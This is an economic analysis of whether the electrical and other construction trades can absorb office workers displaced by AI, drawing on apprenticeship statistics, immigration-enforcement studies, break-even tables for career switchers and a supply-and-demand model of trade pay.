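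Data-centre construction adds to total employment, and so helps offset lost office jobs, when it employs plumbers who have no houses to work on. If builders of data centres outbid busy homebuilders for those plumbers, they only crowd out new homes. Matthew Martin, an economist at Oxford, said that the boom was for now "cushioning the effects of a weak housing market".

A housing recovery would show how scarce the workers are. High mortgage rates have slowed homebuilding, so data centre builders can hire workers from that industry. If rates fell while data centre construction continued, residential contractors would have to compete for the same electricians and raise pay much faster than 2.6 percent.

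### Where the shortage is real

The evidence of a shortage is strongest for experienced electricians, pipefitters and cooling technicians near large data centres and factories. Their pay is rising faster than pay in the same trades elsewhere, and employers are covering overtime and travel. Associated Builders and Contractors reports especially strong demand for electricians who can do precision wiring, and more severe shortages around industrial megaprojects such as chip plants. About a fifth of electricians are over 55, so retirements will keep adding to the need for new workers. Many utilities report trouble hiring, and pay at utilities has risen quickly, so line workers are probably scarce too.

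Construction as a whole doesn't have a clear shortage of workers. Unemployment is low but no lower than two years ago, open jobs fill in about a month on average, and real hourly pay has grown slowly. Homebuilders may struggle to find workers for some trades in some places, but the industry is cutting jobs and raising pay by less than the national average, so its main problem is weak demand for construction.

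Electrical contractors employ about 540,000 electricians. At construction's vacancy rate of 3 percent, they would have roughly 17,000 unfilled posts for electricians, or about 54,000 if the true rate were three times as high. Filling all of them would offset between six weeks and five months of office job losses at Goldman's rate of 11,000 a month. Most of the posts would require someone already trained.

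## Who can fill the jobs: apprentices, immigrants and displaced office workers

A contractor who needs a journeyman electrician next month has to hire one from another firm, because nobody can train one that quickly. Macrina Wilkins of the Associated General Contractors of America warned in October that higher wages only move workers between employers, according to *The profession AI is hitting the hardest* (Green, 2026). That is mostly true over a few months, though higher pay can also lead older electricians to delay retirement and former electricians to return. Over several years, supply depends on how many people enter the trades, finish their training and stay.

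### Training an electrician

A journeyman's licence usually requires at least 8,000 hours of supervised, paid work, plus classes, according to Quartz. That is four years at 2,000 hours a year. Two non-union contractors' associations run four-year programmes, while the standard union programme takes five years and 10,000 hours.

Apprentices are employees who pull cable and bend conduit from their first weeks, and official statistics count them as electricians. Because a new apprentice fills a trade job immediately, the long training delays growth in electricians' employment less than people often assume. It mainly delays growth in the number who can work alone or supervise others, so a site with plenty of apprentices but too few journeymen still falls behind schedule.

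An apprentice in northern Virginia starts at about $26 an hour (Snow, 2026, *AI is great if you're an electrician*), a little under half of the roughly $56 a fully trained electrician earns in the state. Pay normally rises in steps as the apprentice completes more hours and classes.

### More applicants than places

Quartz reports that applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose by more than 70 percent between 2022 and 2024. But an applicant becomes an apprentice only if an employer offers a job. Federal rules also require every registered programme to set a ratio of apprentices to journeymen, so that apprentices have qualified supervision.

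Nationally, that ratio doesn't seem to be the main limit. In written testimony to a House committee, Natasha Sherwood reported that one contractors' association had 21,605 apprentices, or 15 percent of all U.S. electrician apprentices. That implies a total of about 144,000, or roughly one for every five other electricians. Most firms could supervise more apprentices than that.

Employers' reluctance probably matters more. A firm pays for years of supervision, and the apprentice can leave for a competitor as soon as they are licensed, so each firm has a reason to let others do the training. Programmes also need instructors, and the best candidates are experienced electricians, who can earn a lot on site during a boom.

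In Britain, fewer than one in five people on government-funded classroom courses in electrical work went on to an apprenticeship or skilled job in 2025/26, according to Designing Buildings' *Electrical skills gap deepens as apprenticeship starts fall despite surging demand* (2026). Adding classroom places is cheap, but students don't become electricians unless employers take them on.

### How many apprentices finish

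Estimates of the share of American apprentices who finish range from a quarter to almost half, mostly because researchers count differently. *Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States* followed 335,212 construction apprentices between 2012 and 2023. By the end, 24.8 percent had completed their programmes, 40.1 percent had cancelled and 35.0 percent were still training.

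The 25 percent figure understates the completion rate because it counts apprentices still in training as failures. Among apprentices who had either finished or cancelled, 38 percent had finished. Even that is probably a little low, because those who cancel often do so early, while those who finish take four or five years to be counted.

Tracking everyone who started in the same year avoids both problems. Of about 167,000 people who started a registered apprenticeship in any occupation in 2017, 46.8 percent finished within six years, according to Social Finance's *Reaching One Million Active Apprentices Starts with Retention*. For construction, 40 to 45 percent is a reasonable estimate.

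Many apprentices leave quickly. Of the 3,177 construction apprentices who registered in Wisconsin in 2024, 17 percent cancelled within a year, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Apprenticeship Cancellation Rates By Committee* (2026).

In Australia, 71.7 percent of electrician apprentices who began in 2019 completed their apprenticeships, according to NCVER's *Trade apprentices completing at higher rates* (2026). The two countries' systems differ, but if American electrical apprentices finished at that rate instead of 45 percent, the same number of starters would produce about 60 percent more journeymen. Keeping apprentices may therefore add electricians faster than attracting new ones.

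American construction programmes had between 313,000 and 336,000 active apprentices in fiscal 2025, and 38,000 to 43,000 people completed an apprenticeship, according to Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists*. If electrical apprentices finish at the same rate, the 144,000 now training would produce about 18,000 new journeymen a year. Snow reports that roughly 20,000 union electricians will retire each year over the next decade. Registered programmes alone would then produce too few journeymen to replace even the retiring union members, though some electricians qualify instead by logging hours with an employer and passing a state exam.

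### Company and public money

Companies are funding worker training. Lowe's is spending $250 million and the investment firm BlackRock $100 million, according to *This talent CEO says laid-off tech workers are ignoring a $300K* (Angelo, 2026). Quartz reports that Meta has committed $115 million to an academy that offers four weeks of paid training and a guaranteed job on its data centre sites. Google is putting $50 million into a fund meant to train more than 300,000 workers.

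Google's funding comes to about $167 a person, enough for a short course but not an apprenticeship. Four weeks at Meta's academy can prepare someone to assist a crew, but they replace only about 2 percent of the 8,000 hours required for a licence.

The federal government has mostly set targets. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a plan to reach a million new active apprentices, and that June the Labor Department awarded states nearly $84 million to expand registered programmes. If the main limit on apprenticeships is how many places employers offer, money does the most good when it goes to firms that take on apprentices and keep them until they finish.

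### Will 41 percent retire by 2031?

Articles about the trades often warn that 41 percent of construction workers will retire by 2031. The claim comes from NCCER, which sets training standards for construction. An older version in Construction Superintendent's *NCCER Releases Directives to Revitalize U.S. Workforce Development System* said that 41 percent of "the current workforce" would retire by then and that the average craft worker was 47.

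Writers have moved the start date for the 41 percent retirement figure without changing the end date. Pearson's recent guide *From Training to Crew* applies it to "today's workforce", which fits the same number of retirements into far fewer years.

The age data don't support the claim in either form. Workers aged 55 and over made up 21.8 percent of the construction workforce in 2022, according to the National Association of Home Builders (2024). They will all be 64 or older by 2031, but even if every one of them has retired by then, that is only about half of 41 percent. Lichtenberg reports that about 39 percent of electricians are 45 or older. For 41 percent of electricians to retire by 2031, everyone in that group would have to stop work, including people who had just turned 50.

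NCCER's later *Fact Sheets* also give a lower average age for craft workers, 42.9 in 2020, which is four years below the figure in the release.

The number is much closer to the truth if "retire" means "leave the occupation for any reason". The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 65,000 electricians to leave each year, which adds up to 325,000 over five years, or 40 percent of the trade. But most of those who leave are not old, and employers already replace them every year.

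The construction workforce has also been getting younger. Generation Z, born from 1997 onwards, grew from 6.4 percent of workers in 2019 to 14.1 percent in 2023, while baby boomers fell from 20.6 to 14.2 percent, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Is the Construction Industry Attracting Younger Workers?* (2025). These figures are hard to reconcile with another common claim, which Lichtenberg repeats, that the trades lose five workers to retirement for every two who enter. WRE News reported that Anirban Basu of Associated Builders and Contractors expected retirements to slow because the median construction worker was under 42 for the first time since 2011.

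Construction employs slightly more people than at the peak of the housing boom in 2005 and 2006, but the share who work in a trade has fallen from 71 percent to less than 59 percent, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Construction Workforce Shifts* (2026). The industry therefore has about a sixth fewer tradespeople and more managers, engineers and office staff.

### Immigrants and recent enforcement

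Immigrants made up a record 26.3 percent of the construction workforce in 2024 and a third of its tradespeople, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Which States and Construction Trades Depend the Most on Immigrant Workers?* (2026). They make up more than half of the tradespeople in California and Texas. They hold 57 percent of jobs in drywall and ceiling tiles, 53 percent in roofing and 43 percent in general labouring, but a smaller share in electrical, plumbing and cooling work, which often requires a licence.

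The supply of immigrant workers is shrinking. Net immigration fell from 2.7 million in the year ending July 2024 to 1.3 million the following year, and the Census Bureau projected about 321,000 for 2026, according to Construction Owners' *Immigration decline hits construction labor*. Economists at Brookings thought more people might already have left than arrived in 2025.

Enforcement has also kept some immigrants who are still in the country away from work. In the Associated General Contractors survey that Green describes, 12 percent of firms said workers had left or failed to show up because of actual or rumoured immigration actions in the previous six months, and 16 percent said their subcontractors had lost workers.

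Supporters of immigration enforcement argue that it opens jobs for Americans, and laid-off office workers could in principle take some of them. *Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0* (Cox and East, 2026) tested the argument by comparing areas where immigration arrests jumped suddenly in 2025 with areas where they didn't. It looked at farming, construction, manufacturing and wholesale trade, which employ many undocumented men.

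Employment among likely undocumented immigrants who stayed in the country fell by 4 percent in the areas with a surge, with the largest drop in construction. Cox and East found no gains for US-born workers in the same industries and could rule out a rise of more than 0.1 percentage points in their employment rate. Among US-born men with no education beyond high school, employment fell by 1.3 percent. For every six undocumented men who stopped working, about one US-born man in this group did too. Employers didn't raise pay to attract replacements.

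Escobari, Seyal and Beach (2026) also found job losses in *Shock, awe, and economic fallout*, using payroll records instead of a household survey. Employment in 86 cities with surges in arrests fell 0.73 percent below its expected level, a loss of 668,000 jobs, with construction among the hardest-hit industries. They estimate that Americans would have held 51,000 to 297,000 of those jobs, but this range relies on Cox and East's results and so can't independently confirm them. Payroll records also miss cash work, so some of the jobs counted as lost may have moved off the books.

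Both studies compare one place with another over less than a year, so neither shows the national or long-term effect. But research on a rise in immigration is consistent with their findings. Wilson and Zhou (2026) found that unauthorised immigration between 2021 and 2024 raised local employment about one for one, without significantly lowering local wages. If the immigrants had mostly been taking jobs from other workers, total employment would have risen by less.

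### The enforcement programme of 2008 to 2013

Under an earlier crackdown called Secure Communities, local police shared the fingerprints of everyone they arrested with federal immigration officials. It began in a few counties in 2008, reached the whole country by 2013 and removed about 306,000 people from the United States.

*Cracking Down, Pricing Up* (Howard, Wang and Zhang, 2024) compares counties already in the programme with similar ones that had yet to join. The results would have been distorted if the timing had followed the housing bust, so the researchers checked for this and found that neither earlier building nor earlier price rises predicted when a county joined.

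By the third year, the average county of about 500,000 people had nearly 1,300 fewer immigrant construction workers with little schooling. In occupations such as labouring, roofing and carpentry, US-born workers replaced between 21 and 63 percent of the immigrants who left.

The opposite happened in more skilled occupations, including electrical work and plumbing, where the average county lost about 1,300 workers, nearly three-quarters of them born in the United States. Howard and colleagues think that skilled and less skilled workers depend on each other. An electrician can't wire a house, for example, if the builder can't find anyone to frame it. Some of their estimates for US-born workers are imprecise, but the pattern matches what Cox and East found in 2025.

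As the workforce shrank, the average county completed almost 2,000 fewer new homes over four years, roughly a year's worth of building. By the end of that period, the price of a new home of the same size and type was 18 percent higher.

Oddly, construction wages barely rose. In the 2024 version of the study, they were roughly flat in dollar terms for two years and rose by about 2 percent in the third, a change only just distinguishable from zero. Other local wages fell, so construction pay rose by 4.6 percent relative to them, but this wasn't enough to bring in the missing workers. KPMG's summary, as reported by Osmonbekov, says that construction wages didn't rise and puts the price increase at 12 to 17 percent, perhaps from a different version of the study.

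Removing immigrants therefore doesn't free up many skilled jobs for displaced office workers, and may destroy some. It would disrupt data centre construction less than housing, because data centres rely heavily on electricians and pipefitters, fewer of whom are immigrants. If enforcement leaves fewer houses to wire, data centre builders might even find electricians more easily for a while, which would help their schedules but not add to total employment.

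### Willing to move, and moving

In a survey by the job site FlexJobs, cited by Angelo, 62 percent of white-collar workers said they would leave the office for a trade if it offered better stability and pay. That condition explains most of the result, since many people would take almost any job that was more secure and better paid. When the National Association of Home Builders asked 18- to 25-year-olds which field they wanted to work in, only 6 percent chose a construction trade, according to *Young Adults' Interest in Construction Trades Doubles as AI Reshapes Career Outlook* (Rachid, 2026).

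Applications are better evidence because they take some effort. Snow reports that Meta's free fibre installation course drew 35,000 applications in its first week. But nobody has said how many of the applicants came from office jobs, and those who apply may not finish the training.

Counts of people who moved from an office job to a trade are hard to find, but the number of training places limits how many can. If 18,000 electrical apprentices finish each year, and 40 to 45 percent of those who start complete the program, then roughly 40,000 to 45,000 start each year. At Goldman's rate of 11,000 a month, AI removes about 132,000 office jobs a year. Even if displaced office workers took every new electrical apprenticeship, only about a third of them would get one.

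Angelo's headline combines figures for two different groups of workers when it says that laid-off tech workers are ignoring a $300,000 job with 81,000 openings a year. The 81,000 is the older official projection of yearly openings for all electricians, while $300,000 is what a recruiter, Carrie Charles, says electricians can earn with specialist knowledge of liquid cooling or fibre cabling. Charles recommends technician jobs to tech workers, and Angelo gives median pay of $71,000 for those. These jobs use some of the same skills as office work in technology, so they are a more realistic move than wiring switchgear, but data centres need few permanent staff.

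### What displaced workers lose

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, found that Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs at shrinking employers still earned about 25 percent less years later than they would have otherwise. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, found that men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs when unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the long run. The loss was 2.8 years' earnings when unemployment was above 8 percent.

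Unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, so the lower figure is the better guide for now. It comes to about $116,000 for someone earning $82,700, the median for business and financial staff.

Much of the earnings loss comes from changing occupation. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2022) found that the loss fell mainly on people who moved to less skilled occupations. An employer pays an experienced claims adjuster partly for knowledge of claims, which is of no use on a building site. A former adjuster who starts an apprenticeship earns an apprentice's wage, whatever their age. But these studies covered few people who moved into a skilled trade with rising pay, so the long-term loss could be smaller for those who finish an apprenticeship.

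Many office workers are also older than the people who usually enter the trades. In 2024, half of the 30.6 million Americans in management, business and financial occupations were 45 or older, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*. A 50-year-old who starts a five-year apprenticeship qualifies at 55, with perhaps ten years left in a job that involves ladders and heavy cable.

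The difference by sex is larger. About seven in ten office-support workers are women, but women hold only 4.3 percent of construction trade jobs, according to NCCER. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office support to lose 752,100 jobs over the decade. If the cuts fall on women in proportion to their share of the workforce, women would lose about 525,000 of those jobs. The four main trades employ only about 80,000 women, assuming the 4.3 percent share applies to them. Women who start a construction apprenticeship are also more likely than men to cancel it.

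Distance is another obstacle. Designers and consultants tend to live in large cities, while many of the biggest data centres are being built in places like Abilene or rural Louisiana. Travelling union members fill the extra jobs there when construction peaks, as they did in Kansas City, then move on. Moving from project to project is harder for someone with a mortgage and children at school, though northern Virginia and Atlanta have both office workers and data centres.

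Some office workers could move into construction without learning a trade. In the Associated General Contractors survey, 82 percent of firms had openings for salaried staff, such as project managers and estimators. A laid-off project manager from a software company might retrain for one of these jobs in months. But AI may affect these jobs too, since they are office work.

### A 35-year-old analyst becomes an electrician

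The cost of switching to a trade depends heavily on location. Suppose a 35-year-old business analyst in northern Virginia earns $82,700 and leaves for a five-year union apprenticeship. Pay starts at $26 an hour and, for simplicity, rises by $6 each year to the journeyman's $56. The analyst works 2,080 hours a year with no overtime.

| Year | Pay in the trade | Compared with the office job | Running total |
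|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $54,080 | −$28,620 | −$28,620 |
| 2 | $66,560 | −$16,140 | −$44,760 |
| 3 | $79,040 | −$3,660 | −$48,420 |
| 4 | $91,520 | +$8,820 | −$39,600 |
| 5 | $104,000 | +$21,300 | −$18,300 |
| 6, as a journeyman | $116,480 | +$33,780 | +$15,480 |

The analyst is $48,420 behind after three years and breaks even about five and a half years after starting, at age 40. That leaves more than 20 years of work, so the switch is a good investment for anyone who can get through the first three years.

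Where electricians earn the national median of $63,190, the same analyst never breaks even. If an apprentice there also starts at 46 percent of full pay, the analyst is about $199,000 behind after five years and falls another $19,500 behind each year after that.

But an analyst who has already lost the office job gives up less by entering a trade. If the next office job would pay 25 percent less, as the Pennsylvania study suggests it might, pay in the trade should be compared with about $62,000. The table below adds this case and that of a clerk earning $47,400, the median for office support.

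| Pay in the alternative office job | Break-even in northern Virginia | Break-even at national median pay |
|---|---|---|
| $47,400 | ahead from the first year | about 6½ years |
| $62,000 | just over 2 years | not within a working life |
| $82,700 | about 5½ years | never |

The national column is somewhat too pessimistic because the median for electricians includes apprentices, who earn less than journeymen. Overtime would also raise the apprentice's pay. But the example leaves out pay rises in the office job, periods without work between building projects, and the risk of not finishing the apprenticeship, which all count against switching. More than half of apprentices cancel, and an analyst in Virginia who gives up after a year has lost $28,620 and gained no licence.

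Clerks therefore have the most to gain from moving into the trades. They are also the group with the most women, whom the trades have been least able to recruit and keep.

### New entrants instead of career changers

The skilled trades could offset lost office jobs without any office workers retraining. If fewer 20-year-olds choose office careers and more choose the trades, the mix of jobs changes as older workers retire. Shrinking occupations have often adjusted this way. Autor and Dorn (2009) showed in *This Job Is "Getting Old"* that their workforces age as young people go elsewhere.

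So far, employers have responded to AI mostly by cutting junior hiring, which suits this kind of adjustment. Someone who starts an apprenticeship at 20 doesn't have an $82,700 salary to give up and has about 40 years to benefit from the licence. In northern Virginia, that person could be earning a journeyman's pay at 25.

Young people seem to be responding to the demand for skilled trades. Generation Z accounted for most of the change in construction's age mix between 2019 and 2023, and the share of young adults who want a construction trade has doubled from 3 percent in 2016. Snow reports the popular statistic that Generation Z's enrolment in trade schools rose by 1,421 percent in eight years, but this exaggerates the shift because most of the generation was still at school at the start of that period.

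This adjustment can balance the number of jobs without making displaced workers better off. It would also be too slow to keep up with a sudden wave of office layoffs, because each year's school leavers are a small part of the workforce.

Employers would still have to offer enough apprenticeships. About 14.3 million Americans aged 20 to 24 had jobs in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. If an extra 3 percent of them now want to work in a construction trade, that is about 430,000 people, more than the country's total number of active construction apprentices.

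## What large-scale office automation would do to pay in the trades

More applicants can't lower electricians' pay while employers offer too few apprenticeships to train them. If employers offered more places, or if displaced office workers moved into trades that don't require a licence, the newcomers would compete with people already doing the work. Pay could still rise if demand for trade labour grew faster than the number of workers.

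### A supply-and-demand formula

For small changes, a simple formula gives the effect on pay:

percentage change in pay ≈ (d − s) / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

Here d is the percentage by which employers would expand their trade workforce if pay stayed the same, and s is the percentage by which newcomers would add to the supply of workers at that pay. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which employers cut the number of workers they want when pay rises by 1 percent, and the supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of people willing and able to do the work grows after the same rise.

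Suppose demand for tradespeople rises by 4 percent and no newcomers arrive at current pay. If the elasticities of supply and demand are both 2, a 1 percent pay rise closes the gap by bringing in 2 percent more workers and reducing demand by 2 percent. If both are 0.5, pay has to rise by 4 percent.

### How strongly workers and employers respond

Estimates of these elasticities for American electricians or plumbers are hard to find. The closest substitute comes from *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous*, in which Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2025) studied the careers of West German men in 120 occupations. They first measured how often men switched between each pair of occupations from 1975 to 1984. They reasoned that if switching is frequent, many workers are nearly indifferent between the two. They then used changes in pay and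 employment from 1985 to 2010 to turn these switching rates into elasticities.

The average supply elasticity was 2.1, ranging from 0.3 for doctors and pharmacists to 3.8 for nursery teachers. The same calculation gives about 1.6 for electrical fitters, 1.9 for plumbers and 2.9 for general building labourers. Occupations with stricter licensing tended to have lower elasticities.

Böhm and colleagues use a demand elasticity of about 2.1, based on earlier research covering all occupations. The true figure probably varies a lot by customer. Data centre developers may hardly cut back when tradespeople's pay rises, while a homeowner can put off a new bathroom. The examples below set both elasticities at 2, so the formula divides by 4.

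A well-known American estimate is higher, but it measures the supply of labor to a single firm. *Imperfect Competition and Rents in Labor and Product Markets* (Kroft, Luo and colleagues, 2020) compared construction firms that won government contracts with firms that bid and lost. Winners increased their workforce by about 8 percent and earnings per worker by 2 percent, and the full model gives a supply elasticity of 4.1. The elasticity for the whole industry should be lower, because it can't hire from rivals as a single firm can.

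With elasticities of 2, the formula gives believable results for the current boom. Data centres would occupy roughly 1 to 3 percent of American electricians, depending on which estimate of labour per megawatt is right. That much extra demand would raise electricians' pay nationally by only 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The gains would be larger near the big sites, where pay has risen fastest.

### Construction pay after hurricanes

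Because hurricanes create a lot of building work at short notice, they can be used to test how quickly construction workers respond to higher pay. Hurricane Harvey hit Texas in August 2017. *The Price of Disaster* (Ganesh, 2025) compared construction in 41 Texas counties in the disaster area with 60 counties that the storm missed, mostly in Arkansas and Oklahoma. Dividing the rise in employment by the rise in pay gives a rough supply elasticity. The last column repeats the calculation with the average of the four quarters before the storm as the baseline.

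| Quarters after Harvey | Weekly pay | Employment | Implied elasticity | Elasticity from pre-storm average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +7.3% | +7.3% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | +5.3% | +11.3% | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 9 | +5.9% | +12.7% | 2.2 | 3.9 |

By either measure, the response more than doubled between the second quarter and the sixth. Pay rose within six months, but it took a year and a half for enough workers to arrive to make the increase in employment statistically significant.

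The evidence for a slow response is weaker than it sounds. Employment was already up by 5 to 7 percent in the first two quarters, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. Pay was also unusually low in the quarter of the storm, which makes that quarter a poor baseline. At its peak, pay was 7.3 percent above that quarter but only about 4.5 percent above the previous year's average. *Examining the Effect of Weather-Related Natural Disasters on Labor Wage Fluctuations* supports the basic finding, since disasters also raised weekly pay in transport construction across Texas.

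After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, by contrast, construction pay in New Orleans stayed flat or fell. The sociologist Elizabeth Fussell told Bloomberg that tens of thousands of immigrants arrived to do the work, and many local construction workers complained that they couldn't find jobs. Immigration to the United States has since fallen sharply, so a sudden rise in demand today would probably push pay up more.

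Neither storm is a close match for a national boom in electrical work. Contractors in Houston could recruit from Oklahoma, but the country as a whole can't add workers by moving them between states. Storm repair also involves a lot of roofing and drywall, which people can learn faster than wiring. For electricians, an elasticity of 1 or less seems likely in the first year or two, rising towards 2 as apprentices qualify.

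Pay may also respond less than any such formula predicts. *Labour market adjustment in the construction industry*, a study by New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), found that construction wages there rose steadily and responded little to changes in demand. American construction wages barely rose when immigration enforcement shrank the workforce between 2008 and 2013. When pay is slow to adjust, a shortage of workers delays projects. A surplus of would-be electricians would lengthen the queue for apprenticeships, which would protect qualified electricians' pay, and the burden would fall mostly on the people waiting.

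### If AI removed 5 percent of office jobs

If AI removes 5 percent of office jobs in an economy with 60 million office workers and 6 million tradespeople, office workers lose 3 million jobs. If new building also raises demand for trade labour by 3 percent, it adds 180,000 jobs, enough to replace 6 percent of those lost.

If 6 percent of the displaced workers move into the trades, there are 180,000 new workers for 180,000 jobs, and pay doesn't change. If more move, pay falls.

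| Share of displaced workers who enter the trades | Increase in labour supply (s) | Change in trade pay | Trade jobs gained | Share of lost office jobs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | +0.75% | 90,000 | 3% |
| 6% | 3% | 0 | 180,000 | 6% |
| 10% | 5% | −0.5% | 240,000 | 8% |
| 20% | 10% | −1.75% | 390,000 | 13% |

If no displaced office workers move into the trades, the trades gain only 90,000 jobs. Employers want 180,000 more workers at the old rate of pay, but they have to raise pay to attract anyone, and at the higher rate they want fewer. If 20 percent of displaced office workers move, the trades gain more than twice as many jobs as the building boom alone would create, because cheaper labour makes more projects affordable.

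The trades therefore absorb the most people when their pay falls, and their pay rises most when few people can get in. For trade pay to rise while the trades absorb large numbers of office workers, demand would have to grow by much more than 3 percent.

In the last row, 600,000 people move into the trades, but trade employment grows by only 390,000. The newcomers displace about 210,000 people who would have worked in the trades at the old pay but instead leave or never enter.

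### The same sum with actual job counts

The round numbers make the trades look better off than they would be. The United States has about 54 million office employees but only 1.9 million people in the four main trades, so the same percentage loss of office jobs would be much larger relative to the trades workforce. The next table shows three possible outcomes over ten years.

| | Milder | Middle | Harsher |
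|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs lost | 1% (540,000) | 5% (2.7 million) | 10% (5.4 million) |
| Increase in demand for the four trades | 7.5% (141,500) | 3% (56,000) | none |
| Share of losses the new jobs cover | 26% | 2% | 0% |
| Trade pay if 1% of the displaced move | +1.8% | +0.4% | −0.7% |
| Trade pay if 5% of the displaced move | +1.5% | −1.0% | −3.6% |

The milder case uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected growth for the four trades. The harsher case uses a rate close to Goldman's forecast for all workers and assumes that building levels off.

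In the middle case, pay starts to fall once 56,000 displaced workers, or about one in 48, have joined the trades. That threshold doesn't depend on the elasticities, which are the least certain part of the calculation. If workers and employers respond half as strongly as assumed, every pay change in the table doubles, but the threshold stays the same.

Spread over ten years, 56,000 people is fewer than 6,000 a year, which is small compared with the 40,000 or more who start electrical apprenticeships each year. And newcomers affect pay only if they increase the number of workers in the trade. If a laid-off analyst takes an apprenticeship that would otherwise have gone to a 20-year-old, supply doesn't change. By capping the number of new workers, the limit on apprenticeships both protects trade pay and keeps displaced office workers out.

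People who never held an office job can also add to the supply of tradespeople. An extra 430,000 or so young Americans may now want to work in a construction trade. If a tenth of them became additional workers in the four main trades, supply would grow by 2.3 percent, enough to meet most of the 3 percent increase in demand assumed in the middle case.

Even in the harsher case, people already in the trades would lose only a moderate amount. A 3.6 percent pay cut would cost the median electrician about $2,300 a year, far less than most displaced office workers would lose. However, the formula is less reliable for changes this large, and pay could fall two or three times as much in the first few years, before people have had much time to adjust.

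### Which trades the newcomers enter

The pressure on pay would probably be strongest in work that people can learn quickly, such as labouring and painting, which are easier to enter than wiring. Counting all 6.4 million construction and extraction workers raises the threshold in the middle case to about 7 percent of displaced workers, but the people displaced would be unlikely to spread evenly across that workforce.

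German projections suggest that workers in nearby occupations would move into the trades first. Böhm and colleagues combined their elasticities with experts' 2022 assessments of how many tasks in each occupation existing technology could replace. In their projections, building construction's share of employment grew by more than a quarter over ten years, while its pay rose by 0.84 percent a year relative to other occupations. The largest groups of newcomers, most of whom already worked with machines or buildings, came from machine operation, warehousing, building services engineering, construction planning and metalworking.

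The 2022 assessments predate most of the progress in language models, so they probably understate the threat to office work. A historical finding may be more useful now. Böhm and colleagues found that when similar occupations decline together, workers have fewer jobs to move to, so pay falls further and employment falls less. West German lorry drivers, for example, took large pay cuts but mostly stayed in the job because demand also fell for the work they could most easily switch to.

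Office automation could create the same problem on a larger scale. A claims clerk whose job disappears would normally look for work in bookkeeping or customer service, but AI threatens those jobs too. Some clerks would accept lower pay to stay in office work, and others would look for very different work, including in the trades.

### Household spending and company profits

So far the examples have treated demand for trade labour as separate from office layoffs, but laid-off office workers also hire fewer tradespeople.

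Suppose that, in the middle case, each of the 2.7 million displaced workers spends $1,000 a year less on the trades. If a tradesperson brings in $150,000 of revenue a year, that $2.7 billion cut removes about 18,000 jobs, or 1 percent of the four trades. If the 51 million people who still have office jobs become nervous and each spend $100 less, another 34,000 jobs go. Together, these cuts cancel almost all of the 3 percent increase in demand. If 5 percent of the displaced workers also enter the trades, pay falls by 1.7 percent, compared with 1.0 percent without the spending cuts.

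The dollar amounts are only illustrations, but they show that caution among people who keep their jobs could matter more than the layoffs. Companies with fewer office staff would also fit out less office space.

Employers' savings could bring some work back to the trades. If each lost job paid $82,700, employers would save $223 billion a year before paying for AI. Some of that would go to customers as lower prices for insurance or legal work, leaving them more to spend on their homes. Some would go to shareholders, who might build houses, and companies would keep some and might build data centres. About 3.5 percent of the savings would have to be spent on tradespeople's work in the United States to replace the $7.8 billion that the trades lost in the example. That is plausible, but the trades could lose work first, because laid-off workers cut their spending at once and lower prices may take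 years to arrive.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a more pessimistic version of the spending argument. In its model, a company that automates a job keeps all the savings but bears only part of the resulting loss in consumer spending, so companies automate more than is good for them as a group. Falling wages partly correct this, because replacing cheaper workers saves less, but those workers also have less to spend. If pay fell almost to the cost of AI, consumer spending would collapse even if most people kept their jobs.

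### Theories that favour the trades

Economists disagree about automation and pay partly because they make different assumptions about who can do which work. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's widely used framework, production is a set of tasks. Automation takes over some of people's tasks, which lowers demand for their labour. It also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do, and over time the economy creates new tasks for them. For example, liquid cooling for AI servers has given pipefitters work that hardly existed in older data centres.

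The framework has no special category for physical work, so wiring a switchboard stays with people as long as machines can't do it or cost more. The trades therefore look safe while software improves faster than robots, but that doesn't guarantee higher pay. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), automation always raises output per worker but raises pay only if AI and labour complement each other. With the values its authors consider realistic, pay rises, but more slowly than output, so workers receive a smaller share of income.

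A more optimistic argument for tradespeople draws on the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, yet musicians earn far more because ensembles have to compete for workers with industries where productivity has grown. If AI makes accountants twice as productive and firms pay them more, electrical contractors must also raise pay or lose recruits to accounting. The argument assumes that productivity in physical work grows slowly and that workers can move between sectors.

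It also depends on employers still wanting more accountants. If AI replaces accountants, electricians have worse alternatives, and contractors have less reason to raise their pay. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) assumes that workers move freely between private companies and public services, so everyone earns the same wage. If workers could move as freely into and out of the trades, electricians would share fully in any rise or fall in pay elsewhere. Licences and apprenticeships restrict that movement, so pay in the trades follows pay elsewhere much less closely, whether it rises or falls.

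*Too fast to adjust* (2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption, that automation doesn't raise productivity in the sector that takes in displaced workers, so their arrival only lowers pay there. With a demand elasticity of 2, a 10 percent increase in the sector's workforce would cut pay by 4.7 percent. Faster automation therefore reduces the sector's pay more, at least until some of the newcomers leave.

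Data centres give some tradespeople an advantage that these models omit. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into those AI can replace, those who complement it, and those who work only in the rest of the economy. Workers who complement AI gain most if companies need them both to build it and to use it, while those in the rest of the economy gain only in line with national income. An electrician who wires data centres and automated factories resembles the workers who complement AI, and a plumber who repairs houses is closer to those in the rest of the economy. This could help explain why data centres have raised pay at nonresidential electrical contractors but not at residential ones.

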